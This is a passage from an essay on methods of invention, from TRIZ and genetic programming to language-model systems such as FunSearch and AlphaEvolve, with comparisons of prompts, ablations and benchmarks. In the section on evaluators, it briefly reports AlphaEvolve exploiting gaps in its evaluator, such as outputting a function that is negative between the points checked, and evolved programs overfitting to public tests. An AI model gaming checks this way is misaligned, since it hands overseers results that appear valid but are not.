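| State the contradiction | The list of parameters | That weight is what stops the long pipe, rather than friction or bending |
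| Look up the principles | Counterbalance the weight; make the system more dynamic; use pneumatics or hydraulics; discard or regenerate parts | Nothing about kilns |
| Turn a principle into a design | Examples from other fields | That a cushion of air could carry a pipe |
| Judge the design | A preference for cheap, simple solutions | Whether the cushion would hold, and what the air would do to hot steel |

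The choice of parameters can considerably change which principles the matrix lists. In *Enhancing Creativity in 3D Generative Design via a TRIZ-Inspired Text-to-CAD Framework*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wanted a strong but light chair, and chose the parameters "strength" and "weight of moving object". For this pair, the matrix lists segmentation, counterbalancing, dynamics and composite materials. But a chair is mostly stationary, and the matrix has a separate parameter for the weight of a stationary object. With that parameter, the matrix still lists segmentation and composite materials, but has copying and cheap disposable parts instead of counterbalancing and dynamics.

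An abstract principle can also lead to several different solutions. "Use pneumatics or hydraulics" could mean blowing the pipe through the kiln or pushing it with a hydraulic ram. A single solution can also fit more than one principle, as the air cushion fits "counterbalance the weight" about as well as "use pneumatics". Like Pólya's strategies, the principles are easier to recognise in a finished solution than to carry out.

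To judge the air cushion, the engineer has to do some physics. Suppose the pipe is 20 cm across and its wall is 1 cm thick. Each metre contains about 0.006 cubic metres of steel, which has a mass of about 47 kg and a weight of 460 newtons. The air pushes up on an area of 0.2 square metres per metre of pipe, so it needs an extra pressure of

460 / 0.2 = 2,300 pascals,

or about 2% of atmospheric pressure. A longer pipe weighs more but also rests on more air, so the same pressure works for any length. This is why the cushion removes the contradiction instead of finding a compromise. The matrix would have given the same advice if the necessary pressure had been a hundred times higher. The engineer also has to check whether the air would cool the pipe or oxidise its surface.

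### ARIZ and the sparking float

For harder problems, Altshuller developed a step-by-step procedure called ARIZ. He published the first version in 1956, and ARIZ-85B, a version from the 1980s, has nine sections. Sushkov and colleagues use it on a tank of flammable liquid with a float on the surface. When the tank is nearly full, a contact on the float touches the metal top and completes a circuit that lights a lamp. Just before they touch, a spark can jump the gap and ignite the liquid. The main steps are:

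1. Choose the version of the problem that requires the smallest change. Here, the engineer keeps the float and the circuit but has to prevent the spark.
2. State the contradiction both ways. With a current, the lamp works but the liquid may ignite. Without one, the tank is safe but gives no signal.
3. List the available resources and describe an ideal result that adds nothing expensive.
4. Restate the problem as a *physical contradiction*, in which one thing must have two opposite properties. The current must exist when the contacts touch and must not exist when they are apart.
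5. Separate the two properties, in this case in time.
6. Search a catalogue of physical effects for a way to do this.

The solution uses the Seebeck effect, which produces a voltage in a circuit of two different metals if their junctions are at different temperatures. The float's contact and the tank form one junction, and a heated junction sits outside the tank.

ARIZ helps more than the matrix here because each restatement narrows what to look for, and the catalogue contains knowledge of physics. But an engineer might do better to reject the first step and use a float that raises a mechanical flag, which needs no current. The thermoelectric design also needs careful checking. A heated junction typically gives only a few hundredths of a volt, which is too little for a spark to jump a gap but also too little to light an ordinary lamp. The design also puts a heat source near a tank of flammable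 liquid.

Sushkov and colleagues think TRIZ can help with "virtually any inventive problem". They also say it does not support the final step of turning an abstract solution into a working device, so the user needs a high degree of engineering expertise.

### Does the contradiction determine the principle?

There is better evidence that TRIZ helps people generate ideas than that its matrix leads them to suitable principles. Borgianni, Fiorineschi and colleagues (2021), in *The process for individuating TRIZ Inventive Principles*, cite experiments by Vargas-Hernandez, Schmidt and Okudan as showing that TRIZ supports idea generation. They also report that TRIZ's developers didn't follow standard scientific validation procedures, and that other researchers often question the matrix's reliability. Experiments on TRIZ training can't show that the method replaces knowledge, because participants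 bring their own knowledge to the task.

One way to test the matrix would be to take patents granted after Altshuller compiled it, identify the contradiction in each, and see whether the matrix lists the principle the inventor used. If all 40 principles were equally common, four picked at random would include the right one 10% of the time. But some are far more common than others, so the matrix should beat a rule that always recommends the four most common. The judges would also need to identify the principle without looking at the matrix, since many solutions, like the air cushion, fit more than one.

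Borgianni and colleagues ran a related but much coarser test. They collected 161 solutions from 53 papers given at TRIZ conferences between 2015 and 2019, and agreed on the principle that best described each. The 39 parameters would have given 741 possible pairs, so the researchers used three broad categories instead: useful functions, harmful functions and resources. These combine into six kinds of contradiction. The table shows the probability of finding a link at least as strong as theirs between the kind of contradiction and the principle if the two were unrelated.

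| Problems | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| All | 5.3% |
| Human-related, such as management and education | 1.1% |
| Technical and engineering | 1.9% |
| Mechanical engineering only | 81.6% |

The result for mechanical engineering is surprising because TRIZ began there. The field of the problem seemed to matter more than the contradiction. Solutions to the 44 human-related problems used only 12 of the principles, and segmentation was especially common. Making a system more dynamic was typical of mechanical problems. Borgianni and colleagues therefore recommend that designers consider the field before the contradiction.

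This only weakly supports the third premise of the argument against general heuristics, that choosing well depends on knowledge of the field. The 35 principles in use and six kinds of contradiction make 210 combinations, but the statistical test covered only 161 solutions, less than one per combination. The differences between fields may also reflect habit. In a study of solar-cell patents that Borgianni and colleagues describe, Japanese and European engineers favoured different principles even though they worked on the same technology.

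Choosing among TRIZ's tools is difficult too. A 2005 survey of 40 company projects found that users relied on a few combinations of tools and ignored the rest. *An AI-Guided Framework for Making TRIZ and C–K More Accessible* (Seyedi) attributes part of the problem to beginners' gaps in knowledge and their tendency to fall back on familiar ideas. *Enhancing TRIZ through environment-based design methodology supported by a large language model* (Mohammadi and Zeng) adds that TRIZ takes a long time to learn. It also reports that critics find the method weak at processing design problems, the stage where the engineer has to frame the contradiction.

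### Updated and specialised versions

Defenders of TRIZ have responded by improving its tools. Darrell Mann and Simon Dewulf published a revised matrix in 2003, and others have made versions for chemical processing, services and environmental design. For the environmental version, Livotov and colleagues studied 100 environmental patents and 58 industrial techniques, and picked out 20 principles and subprinciples as the most valuable.

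This somewhat resembles the middle reading. The general method is to read a field's patents and note which solutions recur, but people did the reading and decided which solutions counted as the same. Borgianni and colleagues also point out that specialised versions of TRIZ are hard to reconcile with its claim to be universal, and that having many versions of one tool makes it harder for a beginner to choose.

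Databases of physical effects are a better answer to the complaint that TRIZ lacks knowledge. An engineer who needs to move something a tiny, precise distance can look up that function and find magnetostriction, the change in a material's length in a magnetic field. Sushkov and colleagues describe a tape recorder that uses magnetostriction to position its magnetic head. Such a database isn't specific to any one industry, but it contains far more knowledge than a list of 40 principles. The engineer still has to know which function to look up.

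Other defenders treat the principles as a source of inspiration rather than a procedure that determines the answer. This view is easier to defend, but it gives up much of the matrix's purpose, which was to help the user choose which principle to try.

### From hypertext to language models

Around 1990, a laboratory in Minsk began to turn TRIZ into software called Invention Machine. It contained the principles, a set of more specific rules and the database of effects, with examples from patents. Sushkov and colleagues say companies used it successfully on hundreds of problems, but they describe it as hypertext that performs no reasoning. The engineer still had to frame the problem and interpret the advice.

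*AutoTRIZ* (Jiang and Luo, 2024) uses a language model to automate the whole TRIZ process, so the user only has to describe the problem. If the model turns the principle "use pneumatics" into an air cushion, the knowledge it needs comes from its training data, which fits the weak reading.

*TRIZ-GPT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 identifies the contradictions in a problem. On 34 published TRIZ cases, GPT-4 found on average 69% of the contradictions used in the original papers, but only 31% of the contradictions it proposed matched those in the papers. Some of the others may have been reasonable, since a problem can contain several contradictions. On ten cases published after its training data ended, GPT-4 found 54%. It may have memorized some of the older cases, or the newer ones may have been harder.

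Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the principles that the human designers had used, so it didn't have to choose any. They converted its solutions and the published ones into numerical representations of their meaning, and found an average similarity of about 0.82 out of 1. This is weak evidence of quality, because such scores can be high even for texts that have little in common, and the researchers didn't compare the results with solutions written without TRIZ. A GPT-4 invention that was better than the published one would also score lower for being different.

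Finding a contradiction is easier when someone has already solved it. *TRIZ-RAGNER* (2026) extracts contradictions from patents by combining a language model with searches of a TRIZ knowledge base. It finds 83% of them, and 86% of those it reports are correct. Language models without the knowledge base do worse. A tool like this could help researchers rebuild the matrix from modern patents, but an inventor starts without a patent that explains the problem.

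More recent systems divide the work among several AI agents. Szczepanik and Chudziak (2025), in *TRIZ Agents*, gave the agents specialised roles and assessed them on a single engineering case. *IdeaForge* (2026) combines TRIZ with two other creativity methods and drafts patent claims. Its comparison with earlier TRIZ systems lists their features but doesn't measure the quality of their inventions.

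Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write code for three-dimensional models of chairs. Its TRIZ-inspired variants were 4.0% to 14.7% lighter than its original chair. The researchers had framed the contradiction and looked up the principles themselves. They say the chairs remained structurally sound, but they checked only that the code ran and produced valid, editable shapes, and left engineering simulations for later. Crediting TRIZ with the weight reduction would also require knowing how much lighter the model makes the chair when simply asked to.

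### Do TRIZ prompts beat simpler ones?

The most direct comparison is in *IDEAFix*, by Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026). They gave five language models released in 2024 or 2025 variations on 81 short design tasks, from an irrigation system to messages for a political campaign. In two control prompts, they only asked for as many different solutions as possible. In four others, they explained TRIZ and its steps, and in another four, designed specifically for AI, they told the model to avoid obvious or conventional kinds of idea.

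To measure novelty, Carichon and colleagues calculated how far each idea was in meaning from the most similar idea produced by the control prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging their results over each group of prompts gives the following:

| Prompts | Ideas per list | Novelty, all ideas | Novelty, top five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 21.7 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| TRIZ | 11.1 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
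| AI-specific | 19.2 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

TRIZ raised the average novelty, but so did the AI-specific prompts, some of which added only a sentence or two to the control. TRIZ also halved the number of ideas and, on average, did not raise the novelty of the five most novel ideas in each list. One of the four TRIZ prompts had the highest average novelty of all 25 prompts in the study, at 0.54, so the wording matters. The novelty measure also puts the control prompts at a disadvantage, because their ideas define what counts as ordinary.

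Carichon and colleagues measured only how many words an idea shared with the task and how well an older language model could predict its wording. No human judged whether the ideas were useful, so a fluent proposal for something useless, such as a paper clip made of ice, could pass both checks.

The study may also underestimate TRIZ. Only 26 of the 81 tasks were about products, and many of the rest contained no obvious technical contradiction. The models also had to apply the method in a single response, whereas people usually refine their ideas over several rounds. A better experiment would give a model real engineering contradictions with no principles, with the principles the matrix recommends, and with principles chosen at random. Engineers would then simulate or build the results. If random principles worked as well as the recommended ones, the matrix would add nothing, and the benefit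 would come from prompting the model to consider something different.

*TRIZ^a* (2026) uses a more rigorous evaluation, though in cybersecurity rather than mechanical design. It turns TRIZ principles into rules for which changes a language model may make and what evidence they need. A candidate fails, however high its score, if it leaks data, operates unsafely or hasn't been fully replicated. The paper also reports negative results from later attempts to optimise the system.

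## What changed when the proposer learned from data?

TRIZ offers guidance for proposing a design but leaves the testing to an engineer. Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza developed from the late 1980s, instead makes random changes and succeeds by testing a huge number of designs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) kept the testing but used a language model to propose the changes, so comparing them with Koza's work gives some idea of what learned knowledge contributes.

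### Koza's evolved circuits

Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs and scores each one. Programs with better scores are more likely to be used to make new ones. Crossover swaps a random part of one program with a part of another, and mutation replaces a part with random new code. Neither operation depends on what the programs are for, so Koza could use both to design circuits, antennas and industrial controllers.

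For circuits, each program is a set of instructions for growing a design from a simple starting circuit. One instruction might replace a wire with a capacitor, and another might split it into two parallel wires. A standard simulator called SPICE then predicts how the finished circuit behaves. In one problem, a filter had to pass signals below 1,000 hertz and block those above 2,000, and the evaluator added up the errors at 101 frequencies. Koza's system produced a ladder of inductors and capacitors that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917.

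In their 2003 book *Genetic Programming IV*, Koza and his colleagues counted 36 results they considered competitive with human work. Of these, 21 infringed an existing patent or duplicated what it did, and six of those patents dated from 2000 or later. Two more were new inventions that the team thought patentable. The duplicates show that random changes plus selection can reach designs that patent examiners once judged inventive. But the team knew what each circuit had to do and, for the duplicates, that a solution existed.

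The search took a lot of computing. The group's largest machine linked 1,000 Pentium II processors, and the two new inventions came from runs of about four weeks. A run of that length uses about 672,000 processor-hours, or 77 years on a single processor. Much of this time went to testing useless candidates, because a random swap usually breaks a working circuit.

Koza's circuits are probably the best historical case for the strong reading, that general heuristics are enough. The operations that produced new candidates used no knowledge of electronics. But people had chosen the components and the starting circuit, and SPICE contains much knowledge of how components behave. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) add in the FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, that choosing which mutations to allow is itself difficult and requires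 knowledge of the problem.

### How FunSearch works

FunSearch replaces random mutation with a language model that has learned from a large amount of human-written code. It works as follows:

1. A person writes an evaluator that can score any candidate, and a starting program, which can be trivial. Usually the person also writes a skeleton, so that the model has to rewrite only one function.
2. The system picks two earlier programs, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
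3. The language model writes a third version.
4. The evaluator runs this version on several inputs. It rejects programs that crash, take too long or give invalid answers.
5. The system stores the remaining programs and their scores for use in later prompts.

The system stores its programs in separate groups called "islands" and builds each prompt from a single island. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each cleared island with a good program from a surviving one. This stops one early success from taking over the whole search.

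FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 breaks the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. For n = 8, the largest known cap set had 496 strings before FunSearch found one with 512. The skeleton added strings one at a time in order of priority, and the model wrote only the function that set the priorities. Even with the rest of the program fixed, only four of 140 runs found the larger set.

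People contributed during the search for a related result, a better lower bound on the rate at which the largest cap sets grow with n. FunSearch first raised this bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read its program, they noticed that it treated the positions symmetrically in four groups of three. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and the bound rose to 2.2202, a further gain of 0.0018 compared with 0.0004 from the first search.

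FunSearch also wrote heuristics for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 35 units free and another has 60. Best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 5 that may never get filled. FunSearch's heuristics tend to use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, so they would probably choose the second. On one set of tests with 100,000 items, best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and FunSearch's heuristic exceeded it by 0.03%.

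A fairly general procedure produced this domain-specific heuristic, as the middle reading predicts. Lenat had wanted EURISKO to do the same in number theory. But the person who wrote the skeleton had already decided that the solution should be a rule for scoring bins.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of this loop. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed about a million samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files with hundreds of lines, uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples. Its prompts can also include research papers, instructions and the results of earlier tests.

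In mathematics, AlphaEvolve usually writes a program that searches for a good object instead of writing the object itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that make large improvements to a poor object tend to do best early, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later.

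Novikov's team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. For example, in 11 dimensions it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one; the previous record was 592.

Its most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969, needed 49. Saving one multiplication matters because a program can apply the method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices involves five levels of blocks, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, as many multiplications as the older one. Other methods need fewer than 49 for 4 × 4 matrices, but they can't be applied to blocks in this way.

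AlphaEvolve has practical results too. Google's data centres need a rule for assigning jobs to machines. Suppose a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction m of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the machine with the highest score. If c and m are both 0.2, the score is −2.4. If c is 0.1 and m is 0.4, the score is −4.75, so the rule prefers the first machine. This makes sense because a machine that runs out of memory can't use its remaining processing capacity. Google reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of its computing resources on average. In another project, AlphaEvolve made an operation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster than the engineers' own heuristic had.

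Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source program matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) applied the approach to psychology in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*. They had a language model evolve formulas that predict people's choices in experiments. On a planning task, the best formulas averaged 221 on a measure that penalises complicated formulas, compared with 255 for the better of two standard models. Lower scores are better.

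### How much of the knowledge is in the language model?

A system like AlphaEvolve can draw on knowledge in the language model, in what people write for it, and in the evaluator. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these sources by removing or weakening one part at a time (ablation).

Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication with only a small language model, and it did clearly worse. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and found that the gap between cheap and expensive models depends on the problem. On a fairly simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost less overall. On a harder one, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Adding some calls to a cheap model could also give better results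 than using expensive models alone, perhaps because its suggestions were more varied.

The model may contribute knowledge of programming more than knowledge of mathematics. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think FunSearch's model made little use of the context of each problem, and mainly supplied varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Their results didn't depend much on which model they used, as long as it had learned from enough code.

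The preference for short programs also helps. One of FunSearch's collections contains 237,984 strings of digits, but a program of a few lines generates it. Human programmers tend to write short, regular code, so a model that imitates them will tend to propose symmetrical objects. AM got similar help from Lisp, but FunSearch's model learned its preferences from examples.

### What people still supply

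Instructions in the prompt matter as well. When Novikov's team removed the problem-specific context, AlphaEvolve did worse on both problems they tested. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran a similar test on ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt contains expert hints, such as varying the circles' sizes and using a particular kind of optimisation routine. It reached its best known result in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three runs with a minimal prompt. If the hints made no difference, a split this favourable to them would still happen one time in five, so the result is only suggestive.

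Georgiev's team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, gives a more striking example. They used AlphaEvolve to search for a small Nikodym set, a set of points in a finite q × q grid that satisfies a condition about lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points that grew roughly like q log q. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to do it. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of this number, and eventually reached the full number. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint increased the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million.

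The hint may have worked as the Wrights' lift targets did, by showing that the current design wasn't good enough. Or it may have led the language model to draw on a construction in its training data, since mathematicians had already published sets of that size. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert in the problem. They give no figures for this comparison, and the experts presumably chose better evaluators as well as better hints.

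A good starting program doesn't always help. Kwon and colleagues' system seems to have started some runs from an expert's model and others from an almost empty one. Starting from the expert's model led to better average scores on planning (221 against 241, where lower is better), but worse scores on learning (74.5 against 70.6) and memory (56.0 against 52.0). Starting from a good design may keep the search close to that design, much as the airplane inventors stayed close to whatever they had copied.

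The amount of human work varies a lot. Georgiev's team usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that applying it to encryption software required expert instructions, example code and an evaluator.

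### The evaluator and the search space

The system needs an evaluator to choose between programs, but Kwon's team removed part of theirs. This was a check that rejects impossible models, such as those that predict a choice using what happened afterwards. Without it, the system tended to produce models that broke the rules of the task. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit similar gaps in its evaluator. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only certain points, AlphaEvolve may find one that is negative between them. EURISKO exploited the rules of Traveller in much the same way.

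An evaluator can also be correct but unhelpful. One geometry problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Georgiev's team could have counted the touching pairs, but then a cylinder that narrowly missed another would score no better than one far away. A score based on the distances between cylinders gave faster and better results because it rewarded near misses. In Perkins's terms, the change turned a Klondike space into something more like a homing space.

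Changing the search space can help even more. One of AlphaEvolve's problems involves a trade-off between a function and its Fourier transform, which breaks the function into waves. The aim is to minimise a certain number, and AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni's team rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions and make them easier to optimise. Every method they tried then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

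These systems rarely make that kind of change themselves. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* and concluded that transformational creativity, meaning ideas that alter the space of possibilities, is "still elusive". Georgiev and colleagues likewise think AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

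### Is evolution better than repeated sampling?

If the language model supplies most of the good ideas, selecting the best programs and building on them might add little. Gideoni's team tested this with two simple alternatives. One asks the model to solve the problem from scratch many times and keeps the best answer. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring high scores. They gave these methods and ShinkaEvolve a budget of $20 per problem. Here are three of the nine problems:

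| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | From scratch | With earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function and its waves (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Starting from scratch matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and showing the model earlier programs did so on six. This suggests that many complicated features of these systems contribute little. But the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. AlphaEvolve also did better on the spheres, so simple sampling doesn't always reach the best known result, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert help.

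Novikov's team found that evolution did help. AlphaEvolve did much worse on both matrix multiplication and the spheres when it gave the model the same starting program every time. The two findings are compatible if evolution matters mainly on problems where good solutions build on earlier ones. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that Gideoni's simple methods don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. It proposes another simple method, which it reports is competitive.

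A rising score also doesn't necessarily mean that the system is inventing anything. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined 121 runs of four such systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). The most common change was to adjust a number in the program, although changes to its structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. EURISKO wrote rules to avoid repeating its mistakes, and these systems would apparently benefit from similar rules.

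Some of the gains also disappeared on new tests. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on the public tests of a programming contest and scored them on its private ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

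### The bitter lesson

The success of simple methods fits the argument of Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a field into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that use more computation eventually overtake these programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the methods that keep improving as computing power grows.

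There is only weak evidence that a fast enough search can do without intuition. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second, but it evaluated them using thousands of features that its designers had chosen with help from a grandmaster. Koza's circuit search needed less knowledge in the proposer, but it needed a detailed simulator and a great many tests.

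The lesson is more convincing as a claim that programs should learn intuition rather than have people write it in. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games and no advice about strategy. Its neural network learned to suggest promising moves and judge positions, which is close to what Go players mean by intuition. The network learned a good deal of this intuition, and search made the program much stronger. On DeepMind's rating scale, the network scored 3,055 when it picked moves without search, about the same as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a professional in 2015, while the complete program scored 5,185.

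FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also fit this version of the lesson. Their language models had learned from human code which changes are worth trying, so nobody wrote rules for good mutations. AlphaEvolve needed far fewer samples than FunSearch, which suggests that better models make better proposals, although its prompts and evaluators also changed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks didn't have to learn this. He also objected to the cost of ever larger computations. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that learning from data works badly where data is scarce, so people may have to supply more of the structure there.

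Brooks's reply describes the 2025 and 2026 systems well, since people still choose the search spaces and evaluators. But Sutton's claim was about the long run, and he could answer that programs will take over these choices too. Max Welling's objection is harder to answer for new inventions, which have no past data. A program can generate its own data, as AlphaGo Zero did, if it can test its ideas quickly. But many inventions need physical tests, such as wind tunnel runs, that faster computers don't speed up.

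### Inventions that need physical trials

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast, its scores show degrees of improvement, and a person can isolate the part of the program that needs work. Lenat's conditions for automated discovery were quite similar. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that require manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

Cheap tests matter so much because they can make up for poor proposals. If a proposer's hit rate is h and each candidate is independent, the probability of at least one success in n tests is

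1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of at least one success, a proposer needs a hit rate of about three in a million if it gets a million tests, and about 6% if it gets 50. An inventor who can build only 50 prototypes therefore needs a proposer whose hit rate is about 20,000 times as high, whether the proposer relies on experience, rules or training data.

The Wrights tested about fifty wing shapes in three weeks. At that rate, a thousand tests would take over a year and a million would take about 1,150 years. Wind tunnel testing is therefore almost practical for the thousands of samples AlphaEvolve uses, but not for the million FunSearch uses.

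An inventor can sometimes use a simulator instead. Google's scheduling rule shows how to do this fairly safely. AlphaEvolve developed the rule on a simulator that used records from real data centres. Engineers then tested it on recent workloads the search hadn't used and measured the results again after putting it into service. A new kind of device has no such records, so this is much harder.

Physical tests can also be quick if a machine carries them out. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved circuits directly on a reconfigurable chip, which could load and test a new design within seconds. One of the circuits could tell two tones apart. However, it relied on parts of the chip that had no connection to its output, and it worked less well when Thompson moved it to another area of the same chip. Testing on a real chip avoids the errors of a simulator, but the search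 can still produce designs that depend on the peculiarities of that chip.

When tests are unavoidably expensive, a program has to choose them carefully. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, point out that a language model is a poor guide to which designs to test, because a design it rates as plausible won't necessarily perform well when tested. They therefore use the language model to propose designs and a statistical model, trained on the test results so far, to predict each design's performance and how uncertain that prediction is.

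Suppose this model predicts that one paper clip will have a grip of 6, give or take 0.5, and that another will have a grip of 5, give or take 2. A simple rule is to add the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 6.5 and 7. The program would test the second clip, because it might be much better and the result would be more informative.

Yu and colleagues compared their system with a language model that only reflected on its earlier results. After 200 tests, their system's antibody designs had an average binding energy 18.2% lower than the language model's, which indicates tighter binding. In designing molecules to meet several goals at once, their system did 62% better than the language model alone and 63% better than standard statistical search. The language model and statistical search therefore seem to complement each other.

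These tasks appear to have used computed scores rather than laboratory measurements, so the researchers could repeat them at little cost. The statistical model also makes useful predictions only for designs fairly similar to those it was trained on. The first few prototypes of a really new device would have to depend on the language model's proposals or an engineer's judgement.

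## Do present AI systems rely on general method or on learned knowledge of the field?

A language model that proposes a good antibody might have used a method that works in any field or relied on learned knowledge of antibodies. The proposal alone rarely shows which. Researchers have tried to separate the two by keeping the task the same and varying the information available to the model, either by withholding some of it or by training the model on different data.

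### Physics problems with the labels removed

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGym*, turned 97 physics problems into simulated experiments. A language model chooses values for a system's input variables and sees the output, which it can do up to 100 times. Its task is to find the equation that connects them. The researchers ran every problem with four levels of information:

- *Level 1.* The model gets a description of the physical set-up and of each variable.
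- *Level 2.* It gets the descriptions of the variables but not of the set-up.
- *Level 3.* It gets only the variables' usual symbols, such as m for mass.
- *Level 4.* The symbols become meaningless names such as var_1.

Suppose the system is a pendulum. The time it takes to swing back and forth is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. A model can recall this formula at level 1, but at level 4 it has to experiment. Setting both inputs to 1 gives 6.28. Doubling the first input multiplies the output by 1.41, and doubling the second multiplies it by 0.71. This suggests the output is 6.28 times the square root of the ratio of the first input to the second. BACON searched for laws in much the same way, except that it didn't have to choose the experiments.

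The table shows how many of the 97 problems each model solved.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 48 | 35 | 30 |
| o4-mini | 61 | 40 | 31 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 20 | 21 | 12 |

All three models solved about half as many problems at level 4 as at level 1. The information mattered most for complicated systems. When there were ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only at level 1. They partly made up for missing information by experimenting more. Gemini's successful runs, for example, averaged 11 experiments at level 1 and 21 at level 4.

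At level 4, Gemini found 30 equations without any physical clues, which shows that a general method can achieve some success by itself. But Gemini had seen thousands of physics equations in training, which would help it guess the form of an unknown one.

The drop from level 1 to level 4 measures more than knowledge of physics. The descriptions also contain facts about the set-up, so a physicist who knew only that an output depends on nine unnamed variables would do worse too. At level 1, a model could in principle derive the answer without experiments. The problems also came from an existing collection, so the models may have seen some of them before.

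These are early 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better at every level. The comparison between models is also uneven because Claude ran without extended reasoning and could write only a tenth as much as the other two.

### Changing what the model has learned

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, changed the training data instead of the question. They began with an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the estimate is that the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species she hasn't recorded. Many one-off sightings suggest that there is probably a lot she hasn't seen.

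A *monofact* is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model trained on many monofacts will produce more guesses that go beyond its training data. Some of these guesses will be discoveries, and the rest will be false.

Let μ be the share of training examples that are monofacts. Suppose each plausible new candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, and a fraction ρ of the model's new guesses aren't even plausible. If the training set is large and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the share D of its output that consists of discoveries is roughly in the range

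α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ.

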